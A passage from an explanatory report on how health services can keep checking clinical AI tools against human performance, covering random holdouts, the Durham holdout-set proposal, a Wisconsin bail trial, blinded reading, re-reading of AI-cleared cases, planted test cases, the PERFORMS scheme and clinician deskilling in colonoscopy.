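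If all the readers take turns in the holdout, its results describe the ordinary workforce, and everybody gets some unaided practice. With a separate team that never uses the AI, the results would depend on the abilities of a few people, who might have joined because they dislike the software or are unusually good without it. Rotation seems better for judging the whole service, though habits that staff acquire from the AI could still affect their unaided work.

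The programme should also decide in advance when to stop the holdout. If it checks the results every year and stops as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of a false alarm over five years, so it needs a stricter threshold for each check. Stopping once the AI is clearly better, as researchers would in an ordinary trial, would leave the programme without a comparison group if the AI later got worse. It may be better to shrink the holdout after a good result and enlarge it again after the next major change. If the women without AI are clearly doing better, the programme should suspend the AI instead of the holdout.

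The programme can still run the AI on held-out cases, as long as nobody sees the output until the outcomes are known. It then has both an unaided human judgement and an AI judgement of the same mammogram, as well as a comparison of results between the two groups.

### The Durham proposal

The most detailed mathematical case for holdouts comes from statisticians at Durham University, who had a different purpose in mind. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) proposes using them to retrain risk scores without bias. Its main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The ASPRE score uses data from early pregnancy to estimate a woman's risk of developing it. Aspirin lowers that risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors prescribe it only to women who are likely enough to need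 it.

The argument for a holdout runs as follows.

1. Let *f*(*x*) be the risk for a woman with characteristics *x* if her doctor has no score.
2. Let *g*(*x*) be her risk if her doctor uses the score. For many high-risk women, *g* is lower than *f* because the score leads the doctor to prescribe aspirin.
3. The score should estimate *f*, because doctors need to know what would happen if they did not act on it.
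4. Over time *f* changes, for instance because the population gets older, so the score needs retraining on recent patients.
5. If doctors use the score for everyone, the recent records reflect *g*. Retraining on them makes high-risk women look safer than they are.
6. A random group of women without scores provides up-to-date records of *f*.

Suppose a group of women has a 10% risk of becoming ill, aspirin halves that risk, and doctors prescribe it when the predicted risk is above 8%. The original score correctly predicts 10%, so the women take aspirin and 5% of them become ill. A score retrained on their records predicts 5% for similar women, so doctors don't prescribe them aspirin and 10% become ill. This is an example of the performativity problem, and it gets worse the more effective the treatment is.

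It doesn't help to train on women who had a score but received no treatment. Their doctors had seen the score when deciding not to treat them, so they are not a random sample.

### How the cost grows with the population

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare the holdout with never updating the score and with retraining it on everybody. They define the cost as the harm that doctors could have prevented with a perfect score but did not. The main assumptions are:

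- The true risks drift by a meaningful amount, but gradually.
- The score's average squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n* when *n* people are in the training data.
- The cost per patient is proportional to the score's squared error.
- Patients arrive at random times and at a constant average rate, *N* per unit of time, and are independent of each other.

Under these assumptions, the total cost of not updating, or of retraining on everybody, grows at least in proportion to *N*. With a holdout, the total cost can grow as slowly as *N* to the power 2/3. At that rate, a population eight times as large has four times the total cost and half the cost per patient.

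The power of 2/3 comes from balancing three harms. Held-out patients go without the score, other patients get a score with some error because the training group is limited, and the score becomes outdated between updates. The best balance is for both the size of each holdout and the frequency of updates to grow as *N*^(1/3). If the population grows eightfold, each holdout doubles in size and updates happen twice as often, so four times as many people are held out per year. The harm from inaccuracy also quadruples, because there are eight times as many patients but the squared error is halved. The harm from outdated scores quadruples too, because eight times as many patients are affected but each score is in use for half as long.

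This result depends on updating more often as the population grows. If a health service can only update every five years, the loss from drift between updates still grows in proportion to *N*. The holdout remains useful in that case, because with a large population its total loss approaches that of a hypothetical method that could observe untreated risks without holding anybody out.

The claim that a holdout beats every practical alternative is also conditional, because the proof covers only alternatives that stay biased however many patients there are. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that nearly all of them will, since records rarely show how far a score influenced a doctor's decision. This is plausible for a score that a family doctor glances at among other information, but less convincing for a hospital that records every prescription and has a strict rule for acting on the score, where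 analysts might be able to correct for treatment.

### The best size and the pre-eclampsia result

For a single update, the total cost of a holdout with *n* people is

total cost = *k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*).

Here *k*₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a person whose score was trained on *n* people. As *n* increases, more people go without a score, but everybody else gets a better one. In an invented example with 400,000 pregnancies, a perfect score would prevent 2 cases per 1,000 women, and errors in a score trained on *n* women would cause 0.5/*n* extra cases per woman.

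| Women held out | Extra cases in the holdout | Extra cases from an inaccurate score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 19.5 | 39.5 |
| 17,500 | 35 | 10.9 | 45.9 |
| 40,000 | 80 | 4.5 | 84.5 |

The best size is 10,000 women. Compared with that, a holdout of 2,500 leads to 45 more cases, while one of 17,500 leads to only about 6 more. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues likewise advise erring slightly on the large side when in doubt. When the error falls as 1/*n* and the update schedule is fixed, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large needs a holdout twice as large, which is half the share of patients.

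For ASPRE, the researchers imagined a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a model update every five years, or about 400,000 pregnancies between updates. Their first method, which assumes a particular shape for the relationship between training size and accuracy, gave a best holdout size of 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or 2.6% of the total. A more flexible method gave 13,313. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over five years was 8,172 with the first method and 8,164 with the second, so the exact holdout size within this range has little effect on the number of cases.

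These figures are illustrative because the researchers did not have the original ASPRE data and used synthetic data designed to resemble it. The paper is also inconsistent about aspirin. The text gives the risk after treatment as 63% of the untreated risk, but the calculation uses 37%. This mistake affects the number of cases more than the best holdout size, because a weaker treatment would reduce both the harm of going without a score and the benefit of having a better one.

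### From updating a model to keeping a baseline

A holdout that is the right size for retraining a score can be too small to show whether the score still helps. In a holdout of 10,271 women with a pre-eclampsia rate of a little over 2%, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about ±0.3 percentage points. The published figures imply that the score lowers the rate by between 0.15 and 0.3 points, so the holdout could easily fail to reveal that the score had stopped helping altogether.

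The number of people a holdout needs to detect a given difference in outcomes does not depend on the size of the population, provided that the AI group is much larger than the holdout. Large countries can therefore keep a baseline by holding out a much smaller share of people than small countries. If a holdout needs 62,000 women, a programme with two million screens a year would have to hold out 2% for 19 months, while one with eight million could hold out 0.5% for the same period.

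For retraining, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues place the holdout just before each update, so that the data are as recent as possible. Checking whether the AI is still better than people also requires evidence from between updates.

Performativity is a minor issue for an AI system that reads mammograms, so the main reason for a holdout is to compare the system with people. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) discuss both uses in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. They note that accuracy tests on stored data don't measure whether staff can find a score easily, whether they take it into account or whether the resulting treatment works. A random holdout captures the effects of all three because it compares what happened to patients.

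### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

Random withholding is also possible outside medicine. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides after an arrest whether to release the person without payment or require cash bail, a deposit paid to the court. The trial randomized, case by case, whether the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that Kentucky adopted statewide.

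The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the tool's recommendation in about half of them. Seeing it made the judge agree with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly change the rate of either error the researchers counted: releasing somebody who then committed a new crime, and imposing cash bail on somebody who would not have committed one.

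They could also estimate limits on how the tool would have performed by itself, although it never made the decisions. It would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. If unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing somebody who commits a new crime, the data favour the judge alone over the tool alone. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive.

The trial had fewer than 1,000 cases per group, so it could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The researchers present the results as an illustration of their method because the full data were not yet ready. Still, the trial is good evidence that a court can withhold recommendations at random without stopping its work or handing decisions to a machine.

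The judge also saw the recommendation in about half the cases, and could have learned from it. The tool uses only nine factors, mostly about criminal history, plus the person's age. A judge who has seen hundreds of its scores may begin to give those factors similar weight even when the score is missing. The study includes only first arrests to reduce the influence of earlier cases on later ones, but the judge could still have learned gradually.

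### Staff who normally use the AI

The same problem is more serious once an AI system has been in use for years. A radiologist in a holdout may have read thousands of mammograms with the software and only a few without it. That radiologist's results show how well current staff read without the software, which can differ from how well they would have read if the programme had never adopted it.

Suppose two radiologists would find 8.5 cancers per 1,000 women if they had never used AI. After some years with the software, they find 8.5 with it and 8.0 without it. The holdout will correctly show that turning the software off tomorrow would mean missing 0.5 more cancers per 1,000 women. But this difference overstates the benefit of having adopted the software, which is zero here because the radiologists would have found 8.5 without ever using it. The difference can also understate the benefit,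 if radiologists have learned from the AI and now read better without it than they used to.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not consider this a serious concern for retraining a risk score. If doctors have permanently absorbed the score's lessons, then the risk without a score really has changed, and the new score should reflect that. They suggest that a service could also assign some staff only to held-out patients, but this works only if habits from the AI fade between updates. For a baseline, what staff have learned from the AI is a real limitation, because after a few years a holdout cannot show whether adopting it was a good decision. The holdout can still help managers decide whether to keep using the AI with the staff they have, which is the decision they actually face.

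Staff may also be out of practice at working unaided, as in an outage. A programme could give readers several unaided clinic days in a row and compare their results on the first days with those on later days. If the results improve quickly, the initial gap was mostly due to lack of practice.

### The ethical and legal objection

The case against withholding a required AI system has four premises.

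1. The AI gives people better care than they would have without it.
2. A health service should not deny people better care in order to collect information that benefits others.
3. People in a holdout have not agreed to be in it.
4. The law requires the AI for everyone, so nobody can grant an exemption.

If all four are true, a holdout is both wrong and illegal.

The first premise may be true when the programme adopts the AI. Doctors usually justify a randomised trial by equipoise, or real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that a holdout generally lacks this justification, because there is no equipoise if the score has proved useful and no reason to use the score if it has proved useless. But an AI system's performance can change after the trial, as it did with the machine upgrade in Scotland and the new software version in Norway. Such changes make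 the original trial weaker evidence and renew uncertainty about the comparison. A holdout is therefore easier to justify after a major change than in the month after a convincing trial.

The second premise leaves out the harm of not having a holdout. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that without one, everybody may receive worse predictions, whereas a holdout limits worse predictions to a few people. Suppose the AI finds one more cancer per 1,000 women than people do. A holdout of 62,000 women would then lead to about 62 fewer cancers found at those screens, though the programme would find many of them later. If the AI had instead become worse than people by the same amount, screening would find about 1,960 fewer cancers a year among the other 98% of women until someone noticed.

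This comparison is somewhat too favourable to the holdout. Interval cancers would eventually reveal a serious decline, so the holdout's only benefits are showing it sooner and showing whether people would do better. Large benefits to others also do not justify any harm to an individual. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that if it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, a holdout is impossible and the service must accept a less accurate score.

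The risk to a held-out person depends on the system. Chislett and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the Durham paper, compare two examples. A Scottish score called SPARRA estimates people's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year. Family doctors see it as one piece of information among many and have time to act, so withholding it is unlikely to do much immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient could die within hours if its alerts were withheld, and Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout there a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent. Inaccurate predictions are also most dangerous in cases like this, so the systems that most need a holdout tend to be the ones where it is hardest to justify.

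Breast screening falls between these examples. A missed cancer can be fatal, but two radiologists still read a held-out woman's mammogram, which was the standard of care before the AI. The burden would be spread widely. Britain invites women every three years between the ages of 50 and 70, so most have about seven screens. With a 2% holdout, about 13% of them would be held out at least once and fewer than 1% more than once. In their other rounds, they would benefit from what the programme had learned from holding out other women.

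Consent is harder to handle. If the programme asks for volunteers, the holdout is no longer random, and the volunteers may be unusually healthy or suspicious of AI. If it asks nobody, patients who find out later may lose trust in the service. Chislett and colleagues think a holdout without individual consent can be defensible when the risk of immediate serious harm is low. In EDITH, the programme tells everyone and lets them opt out, which seems a reasonable compromise as long as few people do.

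However, once AI use is compulsory, an ethics committee would have to approve withholding the standard of care from a permanent holdout. EDITH's approval doesn't cover this, because its control group receives the current standard of care and the AI is the experiment. Patients would also opt out of the holdout to make sure of getting the AI, whereas in EDITH they opt out to avoid it. If those at higher risk were more likely to opt out, unaided readers would look better because the women left in the holdout would be healthier. The programme could reduce this bias by asking about opt-outs before randomising anybody and excluding from both groups anyone who opts out.

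The fourth premise is true of some laws, but whoever writes a mandate can add an exemption for evaluation. The exemption should limit the share of cases held out, require random selection, name the body responsible for the results and specify who can stop the holdout. It should also protect staff from liability for simply not using the AI on a held-out case, but not from liability for ordinary carelessness.

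An exemption is much easier to include when AI use first becomes compulsory, because staff still have recent experience of working without AI and the randomisation from a trial like EDITH may still be running. A legislature that adds the exemption ten years later can reintroduce random selection, but no workforce will have spent those years working without AI.

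## Human checks on cases the AI has also read

A programme that cannot get permission for a holdout can still use the AI on every case and collect human judgements that the AI has not influenced. Readers can record a verdict before the AI's result appears, re-read a sample of the cases the AI cleared, read known cancer cases mixed into their ordinary work, or take an external test.

### Recording the human verdict first

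In a blinded reading, the order of events matters more than anything else.

1. The viewing software displays the mammogram without the AI's marks or score.
2. The reader records whether to recall the woman, and marks any suspicious area.
3. The software saves this verdict and locks it.
4. The AI's result appears. The reader may now change the decision, and the software saves the new decision separately.

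The programme can then check whether the locked verdict or the AI's was more accurate, how often the AI's result changed the reader's mind, and whether those changes were for the better. A verdict recorded after step 4 would be much less useful because of automation bias. In an experiment in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases.

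Blinded reading is practical on a large scale. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) covers 106,093 Dutch mammograms. Two radiographers (the staff who take the images) read each one first, followed by two radiologists, who gave their first verdict without knowing whether the radiographers wanted to refer the woman. The hidden opinion came from people, but an AI score is no harder to hide.

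If a person reads every mammogram anyway, as in New South Wales, keeping an independent human baseline takes only a few extra clicks and any time that readers would have saved by looking at the AI's marks first. It is much more expensive if the AI clears some mammograms by itself, because the programme then has to pay people to read them.

Blinded reading also needs fewer women than a holdout, because the person and the AI judge the same mammograms and only the cancers on which they differ affect the comparison. If the AI alone finds a share *b* of women to have cancer, and the reader alone finds a share *c*, the number of women needed for 80% power is approximately

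*n* = 7.85 × (*b* + *c*) ÷ (*b* − *c*)².

Suppose that, per 1,000 women, the AI finds two cancers that the reader misses and the reader finds one that the AI misses. The formula gives a sample size of about 24,000 women, compared with 62,000 in a holdout for the same difference of one cancer per 1,000. New South Wales has roughly 46,000 first screens a year, so it could collect enough readings in about six months. However, this method compares one reader with the AI, whereas a holdout compares two complete ways of working.

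Two independent readings can give a rough estimate of how many cancers both missed, long before interval cancers appear. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose the reader finds 700 cancers and the AI finds 750, with 600 found by both. The AI has found 600 of the reader's 700, or 86%. If it finds the same share of all cancers, there are about 875 in total. Together they found 850, so both missed about 25.

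The estimate assumes that the AI does as well on cancers the reader missed as on the others, which is unlikely. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, tested Lunit's software on 328 cancers from PERFORMS, the British test scheme. The software failed to mark the right place for 13. The average reader missed 17% of all 328, so if human and AI mistakes were unrelated, that reader would have missed about two of the 13. But the median human error rate on those 13 was 62.6%, which suggests about eight. People and software tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so the programme should treat the estimate of 25 as a minimum.

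Blinded reading fails most easily when readers don't make an effort. A reader who knows the AI's answer is a second away may click "normal" and only then look properly. The locked verdicts would then understate people's skill. Very short reading times or frequent changes of mind after step 4 would be warning signs. The AI's opinion can also leak, for example if the software sorts the day's mammograms by risk score and the reader knows the suspicious ones come first.

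The AI's score can also bias the comparison after the reading. If a reader flags a mammogram that the AI scored low, an arbitrator who sees the score may dismiss the flag. The woman then has no biopsy to show whether the reader was right, and this verification bias makes the reader look less accurate. Hiding the score from the arbitrator in these cases would help.

### Re-reading what the AI cleared

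Some programmes let the AI clear cases without anyone looking at them. A computer can pick a random sample of these cases for people to read without seeing the AI's score. If a reader finds something suspicious, the woman has further tests, and the programme counts the confirmed cancers.

Re-readers will often find no missed cancers, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit on the miss rate. If a share *p* of the cleared cases contain a missed cancer, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if 3,000 re-read cases contain no missed cancers, the programme can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1 per 1,000. One missed cancer in the 3,000 would raise the limit to 1.6 per 1,000, and two to 2.1.

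A limit of one missed cancer per 1,000 cleared mammograms is loose, because only about eight women in 1,000 have cancer. If the AI clears 90% of mammograms, it could miss about one cancer in nine and still meet the limit. To show that the AI misses fewer than one cancer in 100, the programme would need to check about 34,000 cleared mammograms and find no cancers.

The rule also assumes that the re-readers would have recognised any cancer in the sample. If they recognise only a share *r*, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *r*). In the NHS experiment on automation bias, readers working unaided found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed, and 39% when they could see its output. With 3,000 clean cases, the limit would be 1.4 per 1,000 at a 71% recognition rate and 2.6 per 1,000 at 39%, which is a good reason to hide the AI's score from the re-readers.

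The Norwegian comparison of two software versions suggests that *r* could be much lower. Version 2.1 rated 80,483 examinations as low-risk, and Larsen and colleagues report that 77 of the women examined, about 1 in 1,000, had a cancer found at screening or within about two years. Two radiologists working without AI had found only 10 of the 77. A random sample of 3,000 of these examinations would contain about three such cancers on average, but re-readers who did as well as the original radiologists would find none in about 69% of such samples.

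For the older version, the radiologists had found 32 of the 93 cancers among the low-risk examinations. Re-reading may therefore become less informative as software gets better at finding the cancers radiologists find, because more of those it still misses will be ones that radiologists miss too. Many of these tumours were probably too small to see at the time, or had not yet developed. If radiologists find no cancer in a re-read sample, that is good evidence that they would not have corrected the AI's decisions, but weak evidence that the women are free of cancer.

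### The American rule for cervical smears

US federal regulations (eCFR) already require random re-reading in cervical screening, where laboratory staff examine cells from the cervix under a microscope. A laboratory must review at least 10% of the cases its screeners judged negative, chosen at random from its whole caseload and including some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor or an experienced screener must finish the review before the laboratory reports the results, so the patient can benefit if the first screener made a mistake.

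The laboratory must also compare each screener's record with its overall figures. It uses the reviews to set each screener's workload limit, which can never exceed 100 slides a day and which it reassesses at least every six months. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a severe abnormality, the laboratory must re-examine any negative slides it still has from that patient's previous five years. This will usually reveal more mistakes per slide than a random sample, but the reviewer knows the later diagnosis, which makes a faint abnormality easier to see.

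Re-reading a fixed percentage of cases is a good way to catch mistakes but an inefficient way to measure how often they occur. At 10%, a laboratory with 5,000 negative cases a year re-reads 500. If it finds no mistakes, it can conclude only that its miss rate is below 6 per 1,000, by the rule of three. A breast screening programme with 1.8 million cleared mammograms would have to re-read 180,000. British readers must each read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so this would be the minimum workload of 36 readers. A sample of 34,000 would need about seven. The high-risk cases need a separate count, because including them with the random ones would make the overall miss rate look too high.

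Official guidance says that screeners should not know which slides the laboratory will re-read. This precaution matters less for software, which can't try harder on the slides that will be checked. The re-reader, however, may be biased, because a person who knows that every slide in the pile is supposedly negative has little reason to expect an abnormality. The regulation does not require laboratories to hide the first result.

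The 10% rule also leaves it unclear whether the sample should include slides that a machine cleared by itself. The rule covers cases that qualified people interpreted as negative. For automated screening devices, the regulation tells laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions and any other applicable requirements. A legislature that wanted a similar rule for AI should specify that the sample includes cases the AI cleared by itself. It would also need inspectors to enforce the rule. Under the existing rule, inspectors have cited at least one laboratory for failing to review the required 10%.

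### Scotland's automated eye grader

Scotland has for years used software to clear cases in its screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. The programme covers people with diabetes aged 12 and over. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic Eye Screening standards* (2026) set out the current requirements. The software, iGradingM, decides whether a person's images are clear enough to grade and free of retinopathy. If they aren't, a human grader examines them.

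The programme obtained a large human baseline before it adopted the software. For *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2010) ran the software on 78,601 images that people had already graded, from 33,535 consecutive patients, with clinical experts as arbitrators. The audit shows how the software compared with human graders at that time, but the programme also needs to know whether the software still works.

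According to the World Health Organization's case study *Scotland, United Kingdom*, the programme checks the software's results continuously through internal quality assurance and twice a year through an external exercise. This is a good precedent because the software goes through quality assurance much as the human graders do. Scottish guidance has required a senior colleague to review 500 of each human grader's images every year. If the software had the same quota and reviewers found no mistakes among 500 cleared images, the upper limit on its miss rate would again be 6 per 1,000.

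The reviewers can also be wrong. When Scotland tested its graders on a common set of 100 images in 2008, their sensitivity ranged from 60% to 100%, with a median of 92.5%. A reviewer at the bottom of that range would also miss two in five of the cases the software missed.

There can be far less checked data than routine data. *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (2024), which developed a possible successor to iGradingM, used records from 179,944 patients but had quality assurance grades for only 744 images. The programme may have checked many more images than the researchers obtained grades for. But even if the software had cleared all 744 images and the reviewers had agreed every time, the miss rate could still be as high as 4 per 1,000.

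### Planting known cases

A programme can measure how accurate its re-readers are by mixing in cases with known answers. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. An operator may go a whole career without seeing a real bomb, so airports cannot use real threats to measure how well operators detect them.

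If the operator reports a threat, they see a message that it was fictional and check the real bag again. If they let the bag through, they see a message that they missed a threat. The hit rate is the number of projected threats the operator reported, divided by the number projected. An operator could get a perfect hit rate by stopping every bag, so the airport also needs to count how often operators stop harmless bags.

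Projection also makes threats less rare, and people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If projected threats appear often enough to keep operators alert, security improves, but the hit rate then measures how well operators search when they regularly find something, and they might do worse if the projections stopped.

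Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested radiologists with planted cases in breast screening in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The experiment is strong evidence that a test in which cancer is common can make readers look better at finding it than they are in ordinary work.

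A programme that uses AI can test its readers with planted cancers that its current software is known to miss. Showing readers the software's reassuring score measures how often they catch the AI's mistakes, while hiding it measures their unaided skill. The first measure is *h* in the earlier formula for measured sensitivity, and a fall in *h* would show that agreement between readers and the AI had become less trustworthy.

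A whole programme could plant enough cancers to measure its readers' overall detection rate. With 200 planted cancers, a detection rate of 71% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 77%. New South Wales could plant one cancer per 1,000 mammograms, or about 330 a year, which would raise the number of cancers in readers' work only from eight per 1,000 to nine. But someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see only five planted cancers, far too few to judge their ability.

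Planting a test case in a clinic is harder than adding a gun to an X-ray of a suitcase. The safest method is probably to use a complete old case under a fictional name, because a tumour added to a real woman's mammogram could end up in her medical record. Someone then has to remove the fictional patient before the clinic tries to book her an appointment. Readers may also recognise the case as a plant if it has no earlier mammograms or comes from an older machine. Whenever the vendor updates the software, the programme has to check which of its planted cancers the new version still misses.

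### PERFORMS and two versions of one product

An external test avoids these practical difficulties because it takes place outside ordinary work. Each year British screening centres send difficult cases to PERFORMS, and expert radiologists choose which to include. Readers judge the cases and immediately learn how their decisions compare with the experts'. Once everyone has finished, they also receive anonymous figures on how other readers did. The test is compulsory for readers in the NHS programme, and its organisers know the answers from biopsies or from three years of normal follow-up.

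According to AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*, Chen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that schemes like PERFORMS could assess AI regularly, much as they assess people. In *Keeping AI on Track* (2025), Taib, James and colleagues tested a software update this way. They ran two consecutive versions of Lunit's Insight MMG, the product used in New South Wales, on ten PERFORMS sets with 600 cases in total. They compared the results with those of more than 1,200 people who had taken the same tests between 2012 and 2023. The figures below come from a summary, *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, except for the older version's sensitivity, which comes from Taib and colleagues' other study of the same 600 cases.

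| | Human readers | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 83.2% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity | 79.0% | 87.4% | 88.2% |

The human AUC also comes from the other study. The two versions did not differ significantly, but the newer version's sensitivity was significantly higher than the human average (p = 0.04).

This advantage depends on what counts as finding a cancer. The table counts a cancer as found only if the reader or the software marked the right place. If flagging the correct breast is enough, average human sensitivity rises to 87.5% and the older version's to 88.7%, which is not a significant difference. Marking the right place matters in practice because doctors need to know where to take a biopsy. But a programme that only needs to know whether the woman would have been recalled should use the looser count.

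A programme could run the test before installing an update, but the test is not very sensitive to small changes. The researchers designed their other study to detect a large gap, such as software that missed 28% of cancers when people missed 10%. A version that missed 14% could easily pass. Lunit funded that study but had no part in producing it.

### The laboratory effect

People may behave differently on a test because they know it contains many cancers and that no patient depends on the answer. Researchers call this the laboratory effect. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms that they had originally judged in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen. On average, they performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they differed less from each other there.

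This seems to contradict the planted cases, since radiologists missed more of those in the clinic. One possible explanation is that people who expect cancer flag more mammograms, so they find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. Whether they do better overall depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm.

The effect is a serious problem for comparisons between people and AI, because software does not change its behaviour when cancers become common. In PERFORMS, readers correctly cleared 79% of breasts without cancer, compared with 87% for Lunit's software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that first readers had slightly higher specificity than Google's software on ordinary British screening mammograms. The products differ, and PERFORMS uses unusually difficult cases without the earlier mammograms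 that readers normally consult. Still, the software's advantage on the test may be a poor guide to false alarms in a clinic.

Test scores are somewhat related to performance in real screening. Among 452 English readers, those with unusually poor PERFORMS results found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, while the others found 7.9. Across all 452, the correlation between detection on the test and in real screening was only 0.18, partly because real detection rates are noisy. A reader of 4,500 mammograms sees about 35 cancers, so chance alone makes the rate vary by about 1.3 per 1,000, close to the whole spread of 1.55 between readers. Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025), in *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, also conclude that such tests can reflect real proficiency. In their international group, 2.7% of readers had extremely low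 cancer detection. PERFORMS therefore seems better at identifying readers who need help than at predicting how many cancers a typical reader will find.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Realism | Independence from the AI | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded reading | High, if readers make a proper effort before the AI's answer appears | High, if nothing reveals the AI's opinion early | Every case that a person reads |
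| Random re-reading | Current cases, but re-readers expect to find nothing | High, if the programme hides the AI's score | Thousands of cases for a handful of missed cancers |
| Planted cases | Normal working conditions, but old or artificial cases | The answers are independent; readers' verdicts are too, if the score is hidden | Hundreds a year for a programme, a few for each reader |
| External test | Low, because readers know it is a test and cancers are common | High, as long as the cases come from before the AI was in use | 60 cases per set, but hundreds of readers |

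Blinded reading seems the best choice wherever a person still reads every case, because it requires few extra resources and produces a large, current sample. Where the AI clears cases alone, combining random re-reading with some planted cancers is better than using either method alone, because the planted cancers show how far to trust a re-read that finds no missed cancers. An external test is also useful before an update, but its independence may weaken over time, because future test cases will include cancers that radiologists found only with the AI's help and will lack some that they would have found without it.

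None of these methods can show what would have happened to patients without the AI, because every patient still gets it. Suppose a reader locks in a verdict of "normal", the AI flags a tumour, and a biopsy confirms cancer. This shows that the reader would have missed the cancer, but not whether a second human reader would have found it. And because the woman is then treated, nobody can observe whether it would have become an interval cancer, been found at the next screening or never caused any harm.

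This uncertainty can be large. Suppose the AI finds one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and the interval cancer rate with AI is 1.55 per 1,000, as in the trial by Gommers and colleagues. The rate without AI could then be anywhere from 1.55, if none of the additional cancers would have appeared before the next screening, to 2.55, if all of them would have. Even perfect blinded readings could not show where in this range the rate lies. Gommers and colleagues could report a rate of 1.76 without AI only because their control group's mammograms had been read without it.

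## Testing whether doctors keep their unaided skill

A blinded reading or a test set measures how well a doctor works unaided today. To find out whether AI has made the doctor worse, a programme also needs an earlier measurement, or a comparison with a similar doctor who has never used AI. Few studies have either, and the best of them come from colonoscopy.

### Lost skill, missing skill and lack of habit

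*Ontological deskilling* reviews explanations of how doctors lose skills they once had: they practise less, leave part of the thinking to the machine, and move from doing the task to supervising it. A trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling, a term it credits to Berzin and Topol.

A doctor who has kept their unaided skill can also do badly for a few days because they are out of the habit of searching without the software's marks.

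All of these can produce the same fall in results, and so can a change in the patients. In the invented example below, doctors used to find a growth in 28% of patients and now find one in 22% when they work without AI.

| What has happened | Before AI | First unaided days | After some weeks unaided | Similar doctors who never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors are out of the habit | 28% | 22% | 28% | 28% |
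| The doctors have lost skill | 28% | 22% | Still close to 22% | 28% |
| The doctors trained with AI and never learned | No record | 22% | Still close to 22% | 28% |
| The patients have changed | 28% | 22% | 22% | 22% |

To distinguish lost skill from lost habit, a study would first measure all the doctors unaided. It would then give AI to a randomly chosen half for about a year, before having both halves work unaided for several weeks on similar patients. For trainees, the study would randomly assign who learns with AI and give everyone the same unaided test afterwards. The difference between lost skill and lost habit is a matter of degree, because practice can restore both, but a slow recovery suggests that more than habit is involved.

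Such a study is feasible in a large health service. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) describes how the US Veterans Health Administration gave colonoscopy AI to randomly selected facilities. The study measured the devices' effect on detection, not how well doctors worked without them afterwards, but the same arrangement would supply the data for the last column of the table. Once use is compulsory, that column can't be filled, because no doctors remain who have never used the AI.

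### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and removes any polyps, or growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, cite a study of 136 doctors in which this rate ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each extra percentage point was associated with about a 3% lower risk of later cancer for patients. European and American professional societies set a minimum of 25%. The AI systems draw a box around suspected polyps on the live video.

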